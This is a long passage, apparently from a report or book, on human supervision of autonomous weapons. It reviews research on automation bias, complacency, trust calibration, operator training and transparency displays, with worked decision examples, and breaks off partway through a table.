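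These students thought the aid was fallible. On average they believed it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. These correlations don't establish that the feeling caused the errors, but they fit the idea that people stop monitoring what they regard as someone else's job.

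The aided group still made fewer errors overall. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student on ordinary events and added about six where it failed. It is therefore worth having if all errors are equally serious, but not if an error during a failure is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one. With a weapon, the ordinary error might be missing a truck and the error during a failure might be attacking a bus, so most people would put the ratio far above 1.8.

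### Does more automation make it worse?

An automated aid can describe a situation, recommend an action, or act by itself. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), who gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, especially if it recommended actions. They followed its wrong recommendations even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted them.

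In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar pattern. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people handled its failures less well and were less aware of what was happening. These harms were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which for a weapon would mean going from drawing a box round a vehicle to proposing to attack it.

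The evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, by hand or with one of three aids. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out once the student had confirmed the plan. Students showed similar degrees of complacency and bias with all three. Only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to manual control.

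An earlier experiment with the same kind of task suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them, as a supervised weapon does. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when the automation failed completely. If that result held generally, it would support keeping a human on the loop. But only the second aid imposed a fixed time limit, and participants improved a lot with practice, so Manzey and colleagues consider the comparison hard to interpret.

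Missy Cummings, the engineer who proposed certifying autonomous weapons, tested a simple mock-up of a decision aid for controllers who redirect the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to new targets in flight. She found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and that it created a potential for automation bias. The mock-up lacked the pressure of a real strike, but the decision was much closer to a weapons operator's than reading gauges is.

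### A failure once in 200 runs

Failures of a good machine are rare, so many operators will never see one. If a weapon fails in one run out of 200, and each run is independent, the chance that an operator sees no failure in 200 runs is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

If a system fails on average once in 200 runs, about 37% of operators will see no failures in their first 200 runs, assuming they notice every failure that occurs. An operator who overlooks half of the failures will notice only one per 400 runs on average, so her chance of noticing none in 200 runs is about 61%. Complacency therefore makes operators less likely to notice the failures that would correct it.

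Her confidence has a rational basis, but a clean record is much weaker evidence than it probably feels. Suppose she thinks her weapon is equally likely to fail once in 200 runs or once in 2,000. After 200 clean runs, she should put the chance that it has the lower failure rate at about 71%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 200 with 95% confidence, she would need about 600 clean runs in a row, all in conditions like those of the next attack. If her unit moved from open desert to a town, she would have to start counting again.

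A missed attack may be hard to recognise as a failure, as with the munition that keeps circling. Some wrong attacks are equally hard to recognise. If a drone hits a farmer whom everyone on the shift believes to be a fighter, the operator will count the strike as a success.

### Is "complacency" only a name for a bad outcome?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it is a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like a cause. An investigator learns that an operator missed a failure, concludes that she was complacent, and then uses her complacency to explain the miss. If the machine had happened to work, nobody would have called her complacent. Calling her complacent also blames her for what may be the fault of a design that gave her too much to watch.

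Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more technical objection in 2000. An operator with several tasks ought to look at a reliable machine less often than at an unreliable one. Even if she divides her attention optimally, some failures will occur while she is looking elsewhere. Proving complacency therefore requires showing that she looked less often than she should have, not just that she missed a failure.

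A simple model shows what "should have" could mean. Suppose an operator checks a surveillance drone's navigation every $T$ hours. Each check takes $c$ minutes away from other work. The navigation fails $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as losing $L$ minutes of other work. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the total cost per hour is

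$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

If a check takes one minute, the navigation fails once in 200 hours, and $L$ is 400, the best interval between checks is one hour. By this standard, an operator who checks every three hours is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong on her shift. If she checks every hour and the drone drifts over a border 20 minutes after her last look, she has not been complacent. If engineers made the navigation four times as reliable, the best interval would be two hours.

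Researchers can apply a standard like this in the laboratory. To verify a diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation, participants must open between two and four particular readings, each with a mouse click, and the researchers record which ones they open. A participant who opens one reading when three are necessary has checked too little, even if the diagnosis was right. Bahner and colleagues used this method in experiments in 2008. Depending on the experiment, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and few participants who had checked everything made the mistake.

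This answers Moray and Inagaki's objection, and Dekker and Hollnagel's as it applies to experiments. It does not justify the use of "complacent" in many accident reports. An investigator of a mistaken strike rarely knows how often the weapon fails or where the operator was looking. Without those facts, calling the operator complacent adds nothing to the finding that she missed the error.

The model also fails for a weapon that attacks in seconds. In the model, harm grows steadily until someone notices, but a diving munition does all its harm at impact. If a look is useful only during a 12-second window, an operator who looks once a minute will catch one dive in five. To catch most of them, she would have to watch almost continuously, which Bainbridge says people can do for only about half an hour, so she can fail without being complacent.

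### What training with failures can do

The most promising remedy is to let operators experience failures. In experiments by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, relied on it more without checking. In a follow-up experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of good results does. One well-chosen failure in training may therefore reduce misplaced confidence considerably.

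Telling people about the problem helps less. In another experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the flight simulation with the same kind of aid, working alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, students who were told they could check followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions, those told they must check followed 3.3, and those also taught about errors followed 2.6. Only the lesson about errors made a statistically significant difference.

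The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. Unlike a wrong instruction, which a person can check, a missing one gives her no reason to look at that moment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusions in the published account of training for one- and two-person crews.

Failure training also has limits. Manzey and colleagues identified three ways in which people come to follow a wrong output. Some do not check the other evidence, some see that it contradicts the machine but decide to believe the machine, and some look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. Practice with failures should help with the first, and perhaps the second. It is less clear how it would help with the third, since those operators are already looking at the evidence they need.

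The benefit may also fade. An operator who saw three failures in training and then none in a year of service has reason to think checking is unnecessary. Instructors could repeat the exercises, and Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. Instructors could also plant false targets during live operations, but a crew that expects tests might mistake a real attack on the wrong target for one.

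### Warnings, accountability and a second pair of eyes

In Skitka's second experiment, half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The word had no measurable effect, probably because it appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, which gave students little reason to keep reading it.

Adding a second student did not improve detection either. Students missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not flag. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. A military that adds a second supervisor should not estimate how often both will miss an event by multiplying their error rates.

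Evidence that holding people accountable reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they reanalyzed the data afterward, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The study therefore does not show how a commander could make operators feel accountable, and threatening punishment may not work.

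Pilots in the same experiment also tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that never appeared. An operator who says after a strike that she saw weapons on the truck may sincerely believe it and still be mistaken, which is another reason to keep the video.

Drivers' use of Tesla's Autopilot shows how well warnings work outside the laboratory. In 2016, a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the system, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried it himself. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues. The driver who died in that crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. American regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December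 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to install more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Within five months the regulators were investigating whether the new software worked.

Specific warnings may do better than general ones. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain, not selected for medical expertise, to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group first saw that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the system's answer a great deal. Their trust ratings for individual assessments matched the system's actual performance better than those of the other groups. Experience over the 15 cases did not produce the same improvement. However, the study measured people's stated trust in each assessment and did not test whether anyone acted on a wrong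 one.

For a weapons operator, the equivalent would be to show her pictures in which the classifier confused buses with troop carriers and explain that low sun makes this error more likely. She would then know when to check the classification, which she could not learn from the word "Verify" alone.

### From students to weapons crews

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to weapons crews. Most participants were students, some working for course credit after a few minutes of practice. Soldiers train for longer and know that people may die. If a supervisor noticed only 59% of wrong attacks, the rate at which Skitka's aided students noticed unannounced events, her chance of stopping one in the earlier example would fall from 32% to 20%. This gives a rough idea of how much attention matters, but it can't predict how a real crew would perform.

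The direction of the effect is much safer to generalize to weapon operators. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) reported that radiologists of every experience level read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The Patriot crews in 2003 were trained soldiers, and they still shot down allied aircraft.

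Some differences suggest that crews would do worse than students. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, so students met a failure every few minutes, while a crew may wait months for one. The students also had gauges they knew were correct. An operator has delayed and perhaps blurred video, and when it conflicts with the software's label, the software may well be right. Instructing her to check the label against the video does not give her a way to decide which one to believe.

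Armed forces could find out by testing their own crews, but a realistic test would be expensive. If a weapon fails once in 200 runs, a military would need about 10,000 supervised runs to watch crews respond to 50 failures. It could plant failures more often and finish sooner, but the crews would then be more alert than in service, and the test would overstate their performance.

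## Trust in the machine, and when it is warranted

When the video seems to show a bus and the software labels it a troop carrier, the operator has to decide how far to trust the software. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve a goal in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Researchers still use this definition. An operator a hundred kilometres from the road is vulnerable mainly because her mission could fail and she is responsible for it. The passengers on the bus, who are not consulted about whether to trust the software, bear the physical risk.

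Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is behaviour, such as an operator leaving the attack to the munition. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or distrust it and use it anyway because she has too much else to do.

An operator who cannot intervene relies on the machine whether or not she trusts it. The Ukrainian crew whose ten drones had no link could not stop them after launch, so if the crew distrusted them, it could only keep them on the ground. Logs of aborted attacks are therefore poor evidence of trust. If operators aborted none of 300 attacks, they may have trusted the weapon, or they may have had too little time to abort, such as 12 seconds when they needed 13.

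*Calibration* is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, after the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Performance, process and purpose

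Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into three kinds.

| Basis | What it concerns | What the operator might know about the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does, and how reliably | It hit the marked vehicle in 480 of 500 trials |
| Process | How the machine works | Its classifier goes by outline and heat |
| Purpose | Why people built it, and whether this use fits what they intended | Its designers meant it for armoured columns in open country |

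Purpose concerns whether the munition will do what the operator wants, which may differ from what it did in the trials. Before the bus arrives, she wants the vehicle destroyed, and 480 hits in 500 trials are good evidence that the munition can do that. Once the bus arrives, she wants the vehicle destroyed only if the passengers will survive, so the hit record no longer measures success at her goal. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes a similar point about a system that reliably finds and strikes enemy vehicles but never takes account of civilians nearby. A peacekeeping force could reasonably place more trust in a system that strikes less reliably because it holds back near civilians.

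Between people, trust based on purpose is a belief that the other person means well. A munition has no intentions of its own, so its designers' intentions matter instead, and an operator can take them into account only if somebody has told her what they were. The same problem arises with language models whose makers had civilian users in mind when training them to refuse requests. A commander could not tell from a model's high score on military questions that its makers had never considered his kind of request.

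A system designed with good intentions can still perform badly. The Patriot system shot down allied aircraft, which its designers did not intend. Some doubts do not concern the system's purpose at all. An operator who suspects that jamming has blocked her order needs to know whether the communications link is working.

According to Lee and See, trust tends to be sturdier when it has several bases rather than one. If an operator knows only a munition's hit rate, the munition's first bad miss may destroy her confidence in it. If she also knows that low sun confuses the classifier, she can distrust the classifier in the evening and still use it at noon.

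### When to stop an attack

How much trust is enough depends on what the operator would do with it. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack is wrong, $H$ the harm of a wrong attack, and $C$ the cost of needlessly stopping a proper one. Letting the attack proceed costs $pH$ on average, and stopping it costs $(1-p)C$. She should therefore stop it when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a needless stop, so that $C = 1$ and $H = 9$. The operator should then stop an attack if the chance of error is above 10%. If she believes that the munition errs 5% of the time, she will let it proceed, because she expects a loss of 0.45 from the attack and 0.95 from stopping it. If it actually errs 15% of the time, the expected losses are 1.35 and 0.85, and she should have stopped it. Her mistaken belief adds an average loss of 0.5 per attack, half the loss from a needless stop.

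An equally large mistake can be harmless. If she believed the error rate was 15% when it was 25%, she would stop the attack at either rate. Her trust only has to be accurate enough to put her on the right side of the threshold.

An unreliable abort command does not change the threshold for aborting. If only half of an operator's commands get through, the harm she can prevent and the loss she can cause by stopping the machine are both halved, so neither changes relative to the other. But the benefit of deciding correctly is also halved. With no abort command, that benefit is zero, and how well calibrated she is makes no difference to the result after launch.

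To apply the rule, an operator also needs to know the chance of error in this particular attack, which may be far from the average. Suppose nine-tenths of attacks are in open country, where the munition errs 2% of the time, and the rest are in towns, where it errs 32% of the time. Its overall error rate is 5%. An operator who knows this figure exactly and applies it everywhere will never stop an attack, although she should stop every attack in a town unless she has other evidence that the target is right. Her trust lacks *specificity*, Lee and See's term for trust that varies with the function the machine is performing and with conditions at the time.

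$C$ and $H$ are moral and military judgements that no engineer can measure. If a commander thinks that killing a busload of civilians is 99 times as bad as letting a truck escape, the threshold falls to 1%. A weapon that errs more often than that should not attack without further evidence that the target is right. If nobody will be able to look for that evidence after launch, the commander should not launch the weapon.

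### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement for a machine's. After a reminder that their mistakes could kill children, participants controlled an armed drone in a simulation. In each of 12 trials they saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again, rated their confidence again and chose whether to fire a missile.

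The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It didn't tell them that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them in half the trials, regardless of who was right, and participants didn't learn during the task whether any answer had been correct.

The first experiment used a university sample of 135 participants, of whom 66 faced a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 saw an animated version on a screen. The second took place online with a more varied sample of 423 participants. Some saw the animated humanoid, others saw a plain machine that had a camera and talked in the same way, and others saw a similar machine that gave its opinions only as text.

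| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

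In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance when a machine disagreed with them. The robot's physical presence made no difference in the first experiment, and participants in the second gave way only slightly more often to the two conversational machines (68–69%) than to the one that used text (65%), so a military could not solve the problem by making its software look less human.

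Participants were more likely to change their answers if they rated the robot as intelligent, so they seem to have believed it and not merely deferred to it. They were also more likely to change them when unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Participants were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" than from "enemy", as people should be if they think a mistaken attack is worse than a missed one.

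Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a little harsh in one respect. Someone who is only guessing does well to follow any adviser that beats chance, and 12 trials gave participants little opportunity to discover that the robot did not. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree about four times in 12 with a person who was right 72% of the time, if their errors were independent. It would disagree six or more times in about one in six such runs, so six disagreements are only weak evidence that a robot is useless. But participants also had no evidence that the robot was any good. Those in the second experiment still rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5, and their own 2.85.

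The experiments cannot show whether people distinguish good advice from bad, because no participant received good advice. The researchers did not intend the task to resemble military image analysis, and participants had to rely on memory, whereas an operator can often watch the video again. The participants were most like an operator who has a few seconds to judge a blurred image that the machine has labelled with high confidence.

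In a press release from UC Merced, where he works, Colin Holbrook recommended "a healthy skepticism about AI". Skepticism would have helped the participants in his study, but as a general policy it would also lead operators to overrule software that identifies targets more accurately than they do. Under the stopping rule, how much operators doubt a machine should depend on the evidence about that particular machine, and the participants had almost no such evidence.

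Knowing more about AI may help people judge when to trust it, though perhaps not at first. In a survey experiment published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Respondents received advice from a human or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make sceptics trust AI more without helping them judge when to trust it. But the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, so the result does not show what a longer course would do.

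### Too little trust

Distrust causes missed attacks, and it often begins with false alarms. Suppose the munition's software warns the operator about civilian vehicles near the target, and that such vehicles are present in 100 of every 10,000 attacks. The software detects them in 90 of those 100 attacks. It also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 attacks. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%.

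An operator who finds that 85% of the alarms are false may start to ignore them, but under the stopping rule that would be a mistake. If an attack near a civilian vehicle counts as a wrong attack, each alarm means a 15% chance of one, which is above her 10% threshold. She should look again if she has time, and otherwise stop. If the alarm sounded in 10% of cases with no civilian vehicle nearby, only about 8% of alarms would be real, and she would be right to let the attack proceed. Disuse can therefore be a sound judgement about a bad alarm, and in that case telling the operator to trust it more would make her decisions worse.

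Troops may also switch off a whole system, such as an automatic gun that protects their base against enemy drones, after it shoots down a friendly one. Suppose that in a typical month the gun stops 90 enemy drones and hits one of the ten friendly drones that fly past. If the soldiers had no other defence, leaving it off for a month would save one friendly drone and let 90 enemy drones through. That makes sense only if hitting a friendly aircraft is more than 90 times as bad as letting an enemy drone through, which it could be if the next friendly aircraft is a helicopter with a crew. But the soldiers could keep most of the gun's protection by switching it off only when they expect friendly aircraft.

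Distrust of this kind can last, because soldiers who keep the gun off no longer see it succeed. Complacency can persist too, since operators overlook the failures that would correct it.

People also differ in how they react to the same record. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots as it searched for 30 survivors. Participants adjusted the width of the formation, solved subtraction problems as a second task, and reported each rise or fall in their trust. About a third were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, 8% showed the opposite pattern, and 59% fell in between. The groups come from fitting a mathematical model to a single session per person, so the proportions are rough. Still, two operators who have watched the same munition fail once could well end up on different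 sides of a 10% threshold.

Choosing suspicious people as supervisors may not improve a military's oversight. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that Lee and See describe, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a complacent attitude to automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people with low complacency scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but they present this as an idea for further research.

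### How beliefs about a machine change

An operator with a wrong belief about the munition's error rate could correct it through experience, but people tend to learn too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults three tasks in random order, with ten trials per task. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer. They did not know the AI's accuracy, which was 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each trial, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

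Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Those who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Participants with higher estimates handed over more trials, and those with more confidence in themselves handed over fewer.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the AI was the same each time, and a system that does one task well is somewhat more likely to do another well. The slow updating is harder to defend, because each participant was judged against a standard based partly on their own statements about how one right or wrong answer would affect their belief.

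Slow updating by the munition's operator could lead to many more wrong attacks. Suppose she believes the error rate is 5%, and is as confident as 100 earlier attacks in open country would justify. Her unit then moves to a town where the true rate is 15%. If she followed Bayes' rule and recognised every error, her estimate would reach the 10% threshold after about 100 attacks in the town, 15 of them wrong. If each of her adjustments were half as large, it would take about 300 attacks, 45 of them wrong.

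Her larger error in this example is treating the town as if it were open country. If she gave her record in open country the weight of only ten attacks, she would reach the threshold after about ten attacks in the town by following Bayes' rule, or after about 30 if she adjusted her estimate by half as much as the rule requires. A commander will help her more by telling her before the move that the old record barely counts than by urging her to learn faster. Better still, he could have engineers test the munition in a similar town first, to correct her estimate without anyone being killed.

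The participants' tasks involved grammar and holidays, and they learned the correct answer after every trial. An operator may never learn whether a strike was wrong, which would leave her no basis for adjusting her trust in the machine.

### The operator as a handler

Wood proposes that militaries treat opaque AI systems roughly as they treat trained dogs. A soldier with a combat assault dog can't tell what it is thinking, and it may act against her wishes. She trusts it because she is familiar with it and has a sense of when it may misbehave. He argues that familiarity matters more than transparency for machines too, and that people who deploy opaque weapons should see themselves as handlers rather than users.

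Under the proposal, handlers would take part in training the system, see what data it learns from, and try to trick or break it. Before a mission, they would judge whether the law permits using the system there, and they would halt a strike that seemed too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. They would also be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is responsible for what her dog does when she takes off its muzzle.

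Much of this would help the munition's operator. If she had spent a month trying to fool its classifier, she would know that it confuses buses with troop carriers in low sun, and she might refuse to launch it in the evening. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, and it reflects the research on training with failures.

The analogy is less useful after launch. A dog gives signs of trouble that its handler can read, whereas the munition circles in the same way whether it is about to attack the right vehicle, the wrong one or nothing. A feel for a machine also depends on frequent feedback. The operator gets plenty while she is trying to make the classifier fail, but little in service if it fails once in 200 runs. Because each munition is destroyed when it attacks, she can become familiar with the software but never with an individual weapon, and a software update may change the behaviour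 of every munition in the store at once.

Wood concedes several differences. One faulty program can spread across many networked weapons, and machines fail because of jamming or corrupted data instead of fear. Handlers may come to trust a familiar machine without being able to predict accurately what it will do, so he thinks they also need some technical knowledge. Soldiers may also grow too fond of their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Operators are unlikely to become that attached to a munition that is meant to be destroyed when used.

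His account of responsibility is the weakest part. It is fair to hold a handler responsible for letting the dog go when she could have kept it on the leash, but an operator never had that kind of control if her commander ordered the launch and her link to the weapon then failed.

### Is calibration the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was perfectly calibrated, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. She could also have waited, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

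On their account, calibration makes sense in "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes and can say which answer is correct. In "large-world" problems, some options or outcomes are unknown, the goals may change, and there may be no correct answer to check the machine's against. People can then trust an adviser, but they can also adopt a rule in advance or take small steps that they can reverse.

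The munition's operator faces both kinds of problem. There is a correct answer to whether the object on the road is a bus or a troop carrier, so calibration is the right standard for the software's label. But testers could not score an answer to the question of whether destroying a particular vehicle justifies the risk to a bus beside it. The same objection applies to the stopping rule, because $p$ is the chance that an attack is *wrong*, and somebody must first decide what counts as wrong.

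But an operator with 12 seconds cannot reconsider the mission's goals. Benk and Sokol's advice is more useful to the mission's planners, who have time to choose a different strategy. They could forbid attacks on that road while buses are running, or make each order expire after 45 seconds. Either rule would protect the passengers even if the operator trusted the munition far too much, as long as the weapon enforced it. Benk and Sokol admit that when a decision turns out badly, it is hard to judge it by how people made it. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it, and even fewer would call a strike that hit the bus a success.

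## Showing the operator what the machine will do next

An operator with 12 seconds to stop a diving munition may take the first seven to find out that it is diving. A *display of intent* could give her that information sooner. It shows the machine's current goal, its next action, the reasons for that action and its confidence in the result. "Intent" here is shorthand for values in the software, such as the selected target and the next command in the queue.

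A video feed doesn't show the operator the machine's plan, because a vehicle on the road looks the same whether or not the munition is about to dive on it. An explanation after the strike may describe the plan in detail, but by then nobody can change it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, calls real-time information "transparency" and accounts of past behaviour "explainability". She considers transparency arguably more valuable during an operation, though later explanations can improve an operator's understanding before the next one.

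The Pentagon's 2012 directive required weapons to provide "traceable" feedback on system status, and the 2023 version changed the word to "transparent". A log that engineers read a month later could count as traceable, so the new word fits a live display better. But feedback on system status need not include what the weapon will do next.

A display of intent can lengthen the intervention window, which opens at the first sign of what the machine will do. Suppose the munition announces each dive ten seconds before it starts. With the same delays as in the earlier example, the operator's abort command arrives 13 seconds after the announcement, three seconds into the dive. She has nine seconds to spare, whereas without the announcement her command arrived a second too late. But the munition must commit to an attack ten seconds before it dives, and in that time a truck travelling at 60 kilometres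 an hour could cover about 170 metres and reach shelter.

### Three levels of transparency

Designers often follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The paper defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which covers perceiving what is present, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The last column below applies the model's three levels to the munition above the road.

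| Level | What the interface shows | What the operator's screen might read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goal and proposed action | Order 17 received. Target: marked vehicle. Next: dive at 14:00:30 |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | Outline and heat match target profile. Height sufficient. No civilian vehicle detected within 50 metres |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | Impact at 14:00:44. Chance of hitting target: 94%. Bystanders at risk: none. Low sun: classification less reliable |

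If the bus pulls in at 14:00:22, the first level stays the same, and the operator cannot tell from it whether the software has taken the bus into account. She could tell from the second level. If it still reads "no civilian vehicle detected" while she can see a bus in the video, she knows the software has missed it. The third level would also alert her, because "bystanders at risk: none" is plainly wrong.

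Chen and colleagues think that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, rather than all three levels. They do not expect transparency to increase trust, because an operator should trust a machine less if the display shows that it is unreliable. They expect more information to give the operator more work, though software could offset some of this by calculating the chance of success.

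### Experiments with several vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on people who commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles from a computer. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

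Participants performed better, trusted the software more and found it more usable as transparency increased. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. These results were better than Chen and colleagues had expected.

The experiment's design probably helped. When software goes wrong because it lacks some information, showing its reasons lets an operator who has that information notice what is missing. A weapons operator would be in that position if she had just heard on the radio that the marked vehicle was carrying prisoners. She would gain less from seeing the software's reasons if all her information came from the munition's camera, unless she could interpret the picture better than the software.

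*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger test with 131 Australian undergraduates. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles based on their speed, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen showed only how the software weighed these qualities. In the other half, the screen also showed how the software made its calculations, which environmental factors they included and the predicted effects of those factors on each vehicle.

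With the fuller display, students were better at telling when to follow the advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes other studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones as transparency increased. In one of these studies, drone operators also began evasive manoeuvres sooner.

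### When more information does not help

Earlier results were less consistent. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department. Showing a machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues, additional information made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing the machine's reasons and predicted outcomes improved it, but not when the display also included uncertainty.

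The studies also disagreed about trust. According to Bhaskara, trust in Mercado's experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty, while another study found that trust rose when the display gave reasons and that adding uncertainty made no difference. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, that showing uncertainty did not increase trust further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, yet operators performed better. A military that chose displays by asking operators which they liked could therefore reject the more effective one.

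More seriously, reasons can persuade people to accept bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of their earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software. The transparency also helped them distinguish good advice from bad, but most of the gain came from accepting good advice more often. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

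A display can improve accuracy and still do harm. In a hypothetical example, a weapon proposes 100 attacks, of which 75 are proper and 25 are wrong.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Proper attacks approved | 60 | 70 |
| Proper attacks stopped | 15 | 5 |
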